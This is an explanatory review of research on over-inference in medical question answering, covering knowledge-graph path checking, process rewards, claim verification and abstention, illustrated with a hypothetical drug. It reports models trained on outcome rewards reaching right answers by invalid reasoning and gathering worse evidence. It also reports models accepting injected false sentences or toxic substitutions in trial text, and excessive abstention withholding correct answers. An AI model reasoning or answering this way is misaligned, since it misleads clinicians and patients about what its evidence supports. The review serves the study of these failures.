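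It is also unclear how much the stepwise reasoning helps. When the researchers stopped splitting questions into sub-questions, short-answer accuracy on MedQA fell from 51.0% to 19.8%, but multiple-choice accuracy rose on three of the four test sets. Many of the medical questions are multi-hop, but the system chooses its sub-questions before it reads any evidence, so the tests don't cover iterative retrieval. They also don't check the links the model used to reach its answers.

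### The right answer by the wrong path

*Beyond Reachability* does score the path. Its running example asks which diseases are associated with proteins that the cancer drug imatinib targets. Two paths in the graph end at a correct answer, chronic myeloid leukaemia:

imatinib → targets → ABL1, a protein → associated with → chronic myeloid leukaemia

imatinib → contraindicated in → another condition → linked to → chronic myeloid leukaemia

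The second path connects the right drug to the right disease without passing through a protein the drug targets. It begins with a condition in which doctors should avoid the drug. Both paths would get full marks on a test that scored only the answer, but the second provides no evidence for the conclusion.

The paper's system, ReSemReason, first predicts what kind of path is needed to answer the question. It then compares each path with that prediction one hop at a time, adding 1 to the mismatch for a different relation, 0.75 for a reversed direction and 0.5 for a different type of entity. At the first hop, the ABL1 path has a mismatch of 0 and the contraindication path has a mismatch of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The system converts a mismatch *D* into a weight of e^(−*D*), which is 1 for the ABL1 path and 0.22 for the contraindication path.

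ReSemReason keeps up to four readings of the question in case its first choice is wrong. Suppose it assigns 80% probability to the reading about protein targets and 20% to one about contraindications. The ABL1 path then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.84, and the contraindication path scores 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.38. The search favours the ABL1 path but can still explore the other.

The models now had a graph to search when answering BioHopR questions. Two annotators judged whether each path supported the answer, without seeing which system had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. ReSemReason's top answer was correct 77.2% of the time, but 22.0% of those correct answers came with an invalid path. The baseline, an unguided search with a standard ranking model, was correct 64.1% of the time, and 40.4% of its correct answers came with an invalid path.

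The share of correct answers with an invalid path depends on the set-up. In a separate comparison, where both ranking methods received the same candidates and paths from a guided search, it was 11.1% for ReSemReason's method and 21.8% for the standard one. ReSemReason's score for an answer also depends on the wording of the question and on other paths, so the path it displays isn't the only basis for the answer.

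Ranking paths against one another can't reveal that all of them are bad, because one of them will always rank first. ReSemReason therefore adds a score for how well the paths fit the question in absolute terms. Given only invalid paths, the system accepted an answer 16.9% of the time with this score and 40.7% without it. This is close to a test of over-inference, because the right response was to accept nothing.

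The path from calvoxamide through KVX3 to Halden syndrome has the same form as the ABL1 path. A system like ReSemReason would reject this path as evidence of treatment only if it recognised that the question requires a treatment link.

### Using a graph to decide what to ask

A graph can also help a model identify what information is still missing. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a consultation in which one model plays a patient and another a doctor. The doctor starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. After each reply, it either gives a diagnosis or asks another question, which the researchers count as abstaining.

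Before each decision, the system searches a graph built from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. It collects links related to the latest reply or connected to links it already has, then ranks them by relevance. In one example, a patient has abdominal pain, and the graph connects a class of HIV drugs with acute pancreatitis. This link gives the doctor a reason to ask about medication, but it can't establish that a drug caused this patient's pain.

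The preprint *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method improved diagnostic accuracy by an average of 3.93 percentage points over a baseline in which the same model, GPT-4, relied on its own assessment of whether it had enough information. Conversations averaged 5.74 turns with KnowGuard and 13.01 with the baseline. Both versions wrote out their reasoning and combined several sampled responses. The accuracy gain was 8.65 points on questions from AfriMed-QA but only 1.20 on those from MedQA.

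Adding graph links to retrieved text raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 68.6% while the number of turns hardly changed, so the graph itself seems to help. Ranking the links raised accuracy further, to 72.9%, but the average conversation also grew from 3.1 turns to 6.7, so some of that gain may have come from learning more about the patient.

These results cover medical reasoning with repeated retrieval, though the researchers did not select the cases to be multi-hop. They scored the final diagnosis and the number of turns. For questions that were originally multiple-choice, an LLM judge matched the model's free-text answer to the closest option, so an answer that also contained an unsupported claim could still count as correct. The graph informs GPT-4's final decision but does not restrict it, so GPT-4 can still draw conclusions that no link in the graph supports.

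### What graphs cannot fix

A graph can't supply a link that nobody has recorded. Lee and colleagues put PrimeKG's coverage at 68.1% for drugs and therapy, but only 15.7% for diseases and symptoms. *Beyond Reachability* attributes 12.8% of 125 sampled failures to missing links. In its robustness test, removing 10% of the links that weren't part of a right answer lowered the share of questions with both a correct answer and a valid path from 60.2% to 57.9%. Removing necessary links would presumably lower that share more.

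A system that treats the graph as complete may also take a missing link as proof that no relation exists. PrimeKG, for example, has no link between moxifloxacin and Legionnaires' disease, although the two are related. The system must also match the question to the right entity before it can use any link, and CLADE's ontology experiment showed how often a similar matching step fails.

A wrong link does a different kind of harm, because a system that relies on the graph will use the error as evidence. *Beyond Reachability* added 10% more links to its graph, false but of plausible types, and the share of questions with both a correct answer and a valid path fell to 56.7%. Checking that a path has the right types of relation can't detect a false link of the right type.

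Even a correct link usually omits the conditions under which it holds. The epilepsy passage states that calvoxamide "may reduce seizures in adults with focal epilepsy". As a graph link, this could become:

calvoxamide → reduces → seizures

The link omits the population and uncertainty given in the passage, and it would omit a dose too. A model that reports the link faithfully may therefore overstate the passage. Without the population, a graph can also join a trial in adults to a study in newborns with no sign that the patients differ.

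Developers can reduce this problem by attaching the source to each link. Dang and colleagues attach the original text and an image of the guideline page, so the model can read the conditions before using the link. They also give more weight to links that concern the patient's population. Removing that weighting hardly changed accuracy, but the test did not measure whether the model applied findings to the wrong group.

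### Why a right answer can teach a bad habit

Training can address reasoning that no graph covers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive a high reward. The reward can depend only on the final answer (an outcome reward) or on the individual steps (a process reward).

Suppose a model often sees evidence like the Halden passages, and inferring a treatment from a shared channel matches the answer key 60% of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.6 for making this inference and 0 for abstaining. Training therefore makes the model infer a treatment more often, including in the 40% of cases where the conclusion is false.

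Now suppose half the reward depends on the answer and half on whether the steps are sound:

jump: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3

abstain after sound steps: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Abstaining now earns more unless the jump is always right. But this works only if whatever scores the steps recognises the jump as unsound.

### Checking each step against documents

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score medical reasoning one step at a time. Earlier methods avoided the need for expert labels by having a model continue from each step several times and marking the step as good if the continuations reached the right answer. This has the same weakness as outcome rewards, because an unjustified step that happens to lead to the right answer can score high, and a sound early step can score low.

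In one example, a woman with signs of an overactive thyroid has double vision. The model correctly links her symptoms to thyroid disease in its first two steps, but then attributes her eye problems to overactive nerves and gets the answer wrong. The older method gives all of these steps low scores, including the sound ones. Med-PRM retrieves a passage stating that this kind of eye disease occurs only in Graves' disease, an autoimmune condition. Med-PRM then accepts the first two steps and rejects the later ones, as medical experts did.

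A large language model, given the question, the retrieved documents and the right answer, labelled each reasoning step as correct or incorrect. Yun and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict these labels without being given the right answer. A chain gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a chain whose steps score 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1 even if its final answer is right.

The researchers used these scores to choose among 64 answers to each MedQA question. The baselines were the average accuracy of a single answer and a simple majority vote.

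| Model that wrote the answers | Single answer | Majority vote | Vote weighted by Med-PRM | Answer with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 74.9% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| UltraMedical-8B | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.7% | 76.0% | 80.4% | 80.0% |

Most of the improvement over a single answer came from voting. Weighting the vote with Med-PRM added 3 to 4 points, which is useful but much less than the 13.5% reported in the paper's abstract.

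These tests scored only answers. In a separate check, experts graded 180 steps from six training questions. On the hard questions, their grades correlated at 0.71 with the labels used to train Med-PRM and at 0.31 to 0.34 with labels from the older method. This supports the labelling method but doesn't measure how well the trained model scores steps on new questions. The labels also concern whether a step is correct, so a true step that the documents don't support could still pass.

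Med-PRM covers medical questions that often need several steps. It retrieves documents only once, using the question and a sample of the reasoning.

### How well step checkers find errors

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested step checkers directly. They took 6,500 medical questions with sound reasoning chains and made a second version of each chain containing errors of up to 14 types, which physicians reviewed. In one altered chain, the model invents a blood test result and relies on it in later steps, but still reaches the right diagnosis, a type of ovarian tumour, so an outcome reward would score the chain as a success.

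The main measure averages two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising sound ones. Med-PRM scored 56.1%. It caught 83.8% of the faulty steps but also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 75.4%, the highest of the 20 general and medical models that received only instructions. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on similar examples scored 86.6%. The comparison may be unfair to Med-PRM, which is designed to use retrieved documents too, because the task supplies only the question and the reasoning.

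Even the specially trained model caught only 53.4% of the missing-prerequisite errors, which the researchers created by deleting a necessary step, compared with 97.5% of the errors in numerical values. A checker can compare a wrong number with the case description, but to find a missing premise it has to work out what the argument needed. Missing prerequisites are the error type closest to the Halden example, where the model needs information about what the variants do to the channel.

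A program can check some reasoning steps without a language model. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) applies fixed rules to the steps in assessing a medical study's risk of bias, a task for which guidelines define the criteria. Training with these checks gave an F1 score up to 6.5% higher than training with outcome rewards. The method needs explicit rules, and no comparable rule exists for deciding whether a drug that blocks a channel will help a particular group of patients.

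### When better answers came with worse evidence

*Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) shows how outcome rewards can affect the reasoning of a system trained to judge how strongly published experiments link a gene to a disease. A supervisor model reads the abstracts and sends articles to specialist models, each of which looks for one kind of evidence. The supervisor then classifies the link on a five-level scale from "no known disease relationship" to "definitive".

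The data came from ClinGen, a resource in which expert panels record both their classifications and the evidence behind them. The outcome reward depended on how close the supervisor's classification was to the experts'. The process reward compared its choices of specialist and article with the experts' records. If *s* is the F1 score for that overlap, the reward before any formatting penalty is:

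process reward = 8*s*³ − 4

An overlap of 0.5 earns −3 and a perfect match earns 4, so the supervisor gains little from finding only part of the evidence.

The researchers compared the untrained supervisor with one trained on outcomes alone and one trained on both rewards. They used 220 test cases from expert panels whose records were not in the training data. Evidence F1 measures how well the evidence found by the whole system matched the experts' records.

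| Model | Right classification: untrained | Outcome reward | Both rewards | Evidence F1: untrained | Outcome reward | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.4% | 78.6% | 75.0% | 0.353 | 0.184 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 0.417 | 0.392 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 0.469 | 0.396 | 0.542 |

Outcome rewards greatly improved the classifications but made the evidence worse for every model. Adding the process reward restored the quality of the evidence and changed the classifications by less than 4 points, so scoring only the classifications would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of training.

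The 4B model with both rewards reached an accuracy of 0.732. The abstract reports 0.750 for this setup, but that figure comes from a version in which the specialist models also had extra training.

Even with both rewards, the 4B system found exactly the same evidence as the experts in only 29.1% of cases. It classified 73.2% of cases correctly, so at least 44% had the right classification but a different set of evidence. Some of these classifications may still have had enough support, because one strong experiment can matter more than several weak ones.

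The process reward covers only where the supervisor looks for evidence, so a supervisor could consult every relevant article and still overstate what the articles establish together. MedTrust-RAG's preference training targets that error more directly. The gene-disease task combines several kinds of medical evidence, but it doesn't require a chain of hops and allows only one round of searching.

### Confidence that follows the evidence

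A model can also learn to judge how useful its evidence is before it answers. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) gave models the same question with different subsets of the evidence, sampled ten answers for each subset, and calculated the share that were correct. It then used a method called SuffiCE to train the model to predict this share from the question and evidence alone.

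The researchers tested Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models on two sets of clinical cases and on three-hop questions from the general-domain set Musique. They compared SuffiCE with the untrained model's confidence, a confidence that the model stated as a number, and a standard statistical adjustment of the untrained confidence. The main measure was the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − share of right answers)²

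A lower score is better. SuffiCE reduced it by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained confidence and by 5% to 28% compared with the statistical adjustment.

On multi-hop questions, partial evidence made the untrained model overconfident. In some Musique questions, each hop depends on the one before. When the untrained model had the paragraphs for the first two hops but not the third, its confidence averaged 0.71, but it was right only 6% of the time. SuffiCE lowered that average to 0.16, and confidence rose only once the model had the last paragraph.

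In one case, a newborn had a blocked bowel, and an X-ray showed the obstruction but couldn't distinguish Hirschsprung disease from other causes. Qwen3.5-9B named the right disease in four of ten attempts. Before training, its confidence was 0.99. After training, its confidence was 0.51 with the X-ray and 0.97 once a biopsy had confirmed the diagnosis. A system could use such a score to decide whether to request a biopsy before answering.

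Li and colleagues scored the models' confidence against their answers, not against their reasoning steps. They tested medical and multi-hop questions separately, and gave the models prepared evidence instead of having them search for it.

SuffiCE also counts evidence as sufficient to the extent that the model answers correctly when given it, even if the evidence doesn't fully support the answer and the model fills a gap from memory. In the lovastatin example, a model that reliably guessed the inherited disease would learn to be confident when given a page that mentions only the broader family. SuffiCE can therefore reduce wrong answers while leaving a model confident in right answers that its evidence doesn't support.

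## Checking the finished answer, and what strict grounding costs

Better training does not completely stop a model from over-inferring, so some systems check the answer after the model writes it. Researchers call this verify-and-revise. The system checks each claim separately, so it can fix one sentence without changing the rest.

### One claim through the process

Suppose a user asks what treats Halden syndrome, and the model drafts this answer: "Calvoxamide blocks the KVX3 channel and controls seizures in children with Halden syndrome."

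1. As in claim-level checking, a model splits the draft into separate claims. The system then searches for evidence on each one, using the claim as the query.
2. A verifier finds support for the claim that the drug blocks the channel. No passage supports or contradicts the claim that it controls seizures in these children.
3. The system deletes the claim about seizures, softens it, or corrects it to match the passage: "It may reduce seizures in adults with focal epilepsy."
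4. The system checks the new draft in the same way, because a rewrite can add errors.

Softening the claim is the least reliable of these repairs. "Calvoxamide may control seizures in children with Halden syndrome" is still a claim about patients whom no passage on the drug mentions, even though "may" makes it sound more careful.

### Answers about heart guidelines

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested verify-and-revise on 160 questions about four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from memory, with instructions not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into claims, compared each general medical claim with five retrieved passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, for up to three rounds, with each rewrite checked afresh. The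 researchers did not select the questions to be multi-hop.

The system rewrites only refuted claims. No passage contradicts the claim about children with Halden syndrome, so the system would leave it unchanged. It can catch an overstatement when the guideline sets a limit that the answer exceeds. Of the 59 distinct errors a doctor confirmed, 25 were wrong numbers. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended", and 6 applied a statement to the wrong population.

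The researchers compared four ways of retrieving the passages and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers. They then audited all 606 claims that the verifier refuted in the first round.

| How the system retrieved passages | Claims refuted | Real errors among them | Distinct errors caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables mostly kept whole | 141 | 63 (44.7%) | 42 |
| Tables split into single recommendations or rows | 154 | 72 (46.8%) | 42 |
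| Split, searching only the right guideline | 157 | 71 (45.2%) | 43 |
| Split, searching only the right section | 154 | 78 (50.6%) | 47 |

The last method did best, but it needs to know which section a question concerns, and a user's question may not reveal that.

More than half of the refuted claims were not real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guidelines and the verifier was wrong. Another 50 were correct according to other sources, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

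In the study by Masimov and colleagues, the process reduced the number of errors from 284 to 49, a drop of about 83%, or nearly sixfold. They report that hallucinated content fell about tenfold, but that figure compares the 284 original errors with the 32 answers that contained the remaining 49 (1.7% of all answers).

The corrections introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors. This can happen when the verifier wrongly refutes a correct claim, because the rewriting model then has to change it. The verifier wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong.

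The 1.7% figure also leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After weighting for how the sample was chosen, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. That is more than the 284 errors the verifier caught, although the estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 95 to 963). The share of final answers with an error is therefore probably well above 1.7%.

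A second verifier helped only partly. GPT-5.4 rejudged 906 of the claims from the same passages and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini 74.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.505), but it also upheld 113 of the 235 false refutations. The disagreements were more useful, because disputed claims were wrong more often. Among the accepted claims in the doctor's sample, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89, so disputed claims are good candidates for a doctor's review.

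A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the distinct errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues recommend running the process three times where catching errors matters most. But each run started from a new draft, so a run may have "missed" some errors because its draft never contained them.

### Marking claims instead of rewriting them

A system can avoid damaging correct claims by showing the reader its verdict on each claim instead of changing the text. *VerifAI* (Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical search engine that works this way. A small language model, Mistral-7B, writes an answer from ten PubMed abstracts and cites an abstract after each claim. A classifier then compares each claim with the cited abstract. The interface shows supported claims in green, partly supported ones in orange, contradicted ones in red and sentences without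 a citation in grey.

On 122 claim-abstract pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the classifier was 89% accurate, compared with 80% to 81% for three versions of GPT-4. The paper's abstract attributes this result to HealthVer, a set of health claims about COVID-19, but the reported comparison used SciFact. On HealthVer, its accuracy was only 52%. It recognised 29% of the supported claims and 27% of the contradicted ones, and labelled most of the others in both groups "no evidence". That error is safer than approving unsupported claims, but readers who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

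The researchers also ran the whole system on 178 biomedical questions. The classifier's verdicts matched those of GPT-4 models in 81% to 84% of cases. This is weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because the classifier had outperformed the same models on SciFact. The system ran one search per question, and the researchers did not choose the questions to require several hops.

A checker also has to confirm that the cited text supports the claim, as well as that the text is real. *VERGE* (2026) checks and corrects claims about bowel cancer symptoms in patients' notes. It reports that only 12.5% of the 367 claims needing correction had weak grounding in the notes. A more common fault was citing genuine text for the wrong clinical claim.

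### Can separate checks catch a faulty join?

Checking claims one at a time can catch a faulty join only if the joined conclusion is on the list of claims. If the answer states that calvoxamide treats Halden syndrome, the verifier can look for support and find none. But an answer can also suggest this without stating it:

"Children with Halden syndrome carry KVX3 variants more often than healthy children do. Calvoxamide blocks the KVX3 channel and may reduce seizures in adults with focal epilepsy."

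The passages support both sentences, but together the sentences read as a recommendation when they answer a question about what treats the syndrome. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can mislead when readers infer more than its premises support. The survey also found no criterion in the literature that guarantees a claim stays true when a program splits it into parts.

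Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested an extreme case by reordering the events in summaries of books and television episodes, so that every event was true but the story implied false causes. FactScore, which checks each fact separately, could not distinguish these versions from accurate summaries (AUROC 0.50, no better than guessing). The model behind it, GPT-4o-mini, did better when it judged the whole text at once, but reached only 0.64. The material is fiction and the models are old, but a newer model would have the same problem if it saw only one unchanged fact at a time.

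*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on clinical trial reports, which is closer to the medical problem. The most prominent part of each false claim was true, and the error was in a less obvious part, such as a relationship between two findings in the same report. All eight commercial models rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims. GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94.1% to 88.7%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 86.6% to 73.9%.

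The researchers then gave the models a list of the relevant facts, which made no consistent difference, but statements of how the facts related to one another did help. They also told Gemini 3.0 Flash to split each claim into parts and require support for every part. It rejected more of the false claims, but also more of the true ones.

These results suggest that a verifier should read the whole conclusion alongside all the passages, and that a person or system must state the link between them explicitly. Once a system writes the missing premise about the KVX3 channel as a claim, it can search for evidence and find none. Liu and colleagues tested claims that contradict a report, without any searching, so a link that is merely unsupported could be harder to detect.

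### When the text itself is wrong

A support check compares the answer with the retrieved text, so it will pass a false claim that also appears in the text. This failure is the opposite of over-inference, because the model follows its evidence too closely instead of going beyond it.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to classify the treatment's effect on an outcome as an increase, a decrease, no change or uncertain.

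Without the trial reports, the models often answered "uncertain". With them, they mostly gave the answer that had been right for the original treatment. Instructions to be sceptical helped little. When the researchers replaced the real treatment, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average, even with those instructions. When the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that the model had noticed anything odd.

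Some of this behaviour is reasonable. The models were asked what "these studies" showed, and a made-up word could be the name of a new drug. A model that rejected every unfamiliar treatment would be useless for reading new research. Reporting, without a warning, that mustard gas improves a patient's health is much harder to defend. Mo and colleagues do not settle where the boundary between faithfulness and safety should lie, but they conclude that current models don't seem to have one.

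More ordinary falsehoods also mislead models. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added to each of 10,932 medical questions one false sentence supporting a wrong option. Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Models no longer gave the correct answer to 51.5% of the questions they had originally got right.

Models gave up a right answer 69.5% of the time when the false sentence seemed to come from an authority such as a guideline, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 18.5% when it came from a patient. False sentences that invented an exception to a medical rule were among the most damaging. Retrieval systems could be especially vulnerable, because retrieved text often looks like a guideline and often contains exceptions. However, most of these tests involved no retrieval, and the questions were not specifically multi-hop.

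When the researchers added a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others, accuracy recovered to 70.5%, but the models still abandoned 18.7% of their right answers. Warning the models that the added text might be false reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 10 to 14 points in three models. Like the safety instructions described earlier, the warning helped only partially. On a set of very hard questions, letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources cut the rate of abandoned answers from 81.5% to 16.1%. A smaller Gemini model with the same tools still abandoned 40.7% of its right answers.

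A follow-up study suggests that these models seem to defer too much to whatever the text says, rather than hold too strictly to evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared the fabricated evidence with a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated evidence and 49% of the time after the assertion, and two other models showed the same pattern. A model that required support for each claim should have resisted the assertion more, because it came with no reasons.

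### What abstaining costs

Holding a model to its evidence also means that it answers fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Suppose a system receives 100 questions and can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Abstain when in doubt | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
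| Abstain unless nearly certain | 50 | 49 | 1 | 98% |

Abstaining when in doubt withholds 8 right answers and prevents 12 wrong ones. A stricter policy withholds another 23 right answers and prevents 7 more wrong ones. The stricter policy is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good (23 ÷ 7). A system can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers by answering only the easiest ones, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many right answers it withholds.

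*CLAIMGATE* (2026) introduces a checker for spoken legal and clinical claims. When the checker had to restate the claim and quote the evidence before comparing them, it made 5 serious errors on 141 claims, and 13 when it gave a verdict directly. Overall accuracy was the same, but the more careful version gave a verdict on only 72% of the claims. The test included claims about traffic law, so these figures are not purely medical.

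Letting a model abstain can also remove more right answers than wrong ones. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of 3,996 answer options to medical questions was right, using reasoning derived from a knowledge graph. When it had to choose true or false, it was right on 95.6% of them. When it could also answer "unknown", it did so for 3.2%, and the share it got right fell to 92.9%. The share it got wrong fell only from 4.4% to 3.9%, so abstaining removed about five right verdicts for each wrong one. Multiple-choice options make abstention look worse than it would in a clinic, because three options in four are wrong and a guess of "false" is usually right.

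### Adding evidence only when the model abstains

Ranjan and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu, among other places, treat an abstention as a signal to look for more information. Their framework works as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning on a question without choosing an option.
2. It judges each option separately against that reasoning, as true, false or unknown.
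3. If it marks any option "unknown", the system looks up that option's definition and synonyms in SNOMED CT, a large clinical ontology.
4. The model judges all the options again with the added definitions.

On 1,000 questions from the MedReason set, GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual options rose from 92.0% to 96.2% between the two rounds of judging, and its coverage rose from 97.6% to 99.5%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.4%.

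The definitions probably don't account for all of GPT-5.5's gain. It had marked only 95 options "unknown", and it got 64 of them right in the second round. Those 64 account for 1.6 percentage points of the 4.2-point gain, so the rest must have come from options it had already answered. One likely reason is that the second prompt tells the model that exactly one option is right and instructs it to compare them all, whereas the first prompt shows it one option at a time.

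Ranjan and colleagues tested this by repeating the second round without the definitions, and accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. But they used just 100 questions, which would have contained about ten abstentions at the same rate. The reported gain in whole questions answered correctly is also puzzling, because it is 9.6 points, or 96 of the 1,000 questions, and 95 abstentions could have triggered a second round on at most 95.

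The framework also doesn't show that the new answers are supported. The reasoning in step 1 comes from the model's parametric knowledge, and a definition rarely settles a medical question. In one example, the system looked up "posture" to answer a question about what a certain nerve pathway influences. The model reached the right verdict, but a definition of posture can't show which pathway controls it. Likewise, looking up "calvoxamide" would not show whether it helps in Halden syndrome, and the first response to that question, "unknown", was right. These tests involve medical reasoning with one extra lookup, and the researchers did not select the questions to be multi-hop.

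### Should a medical system use background knowledge?

One position is that a medical system should assert only what its sources support. A doctor can then check every claim, and the system won't present outdated information from its training as current guidance. Masimov and colleagues found that some of GPT-5.4's claims followed a different version of a guideline from the one in force. Supporters can also point out that a model's errors sound as confident as its correct statements, so a user can't tell which of its recalled claims to trust.

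Strict grounding can weaken correct claims, because no collection of sources contains everything a doctor needs. In the cardiology study, 18 distinct claims were correct according to other sources but absent from the guidelines. The system weakened 11 of them until they passed the verifier. Strict grounding also gives a model no basis for questioning a trial report that recommends mustard gas.

The other position is that a system should use sound background knowledge as long as it labels that knowledge as such. Zhou and colleagues' results support this, because the models had answered the questions correctly from their own knowledge before a false sentence led them to change their answers. Labeling also lets readers decide how much weight to give an unsourced claim.

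This position depends on the model correctly labelling each claim as coming from a passage or from memory, and on the user seeing the label. A labelled claim can still be wrong, and a patient may not be able to tell.

Neither position allows a system to present background knowledge as a finding from the sources, so the two are closer than they first appear. A system could also freely use background knowledge as a reason to doubt a source but require evidence before recommending a treatment. This would cast needless doubt on some new findings that conflict with what the model learned in training.
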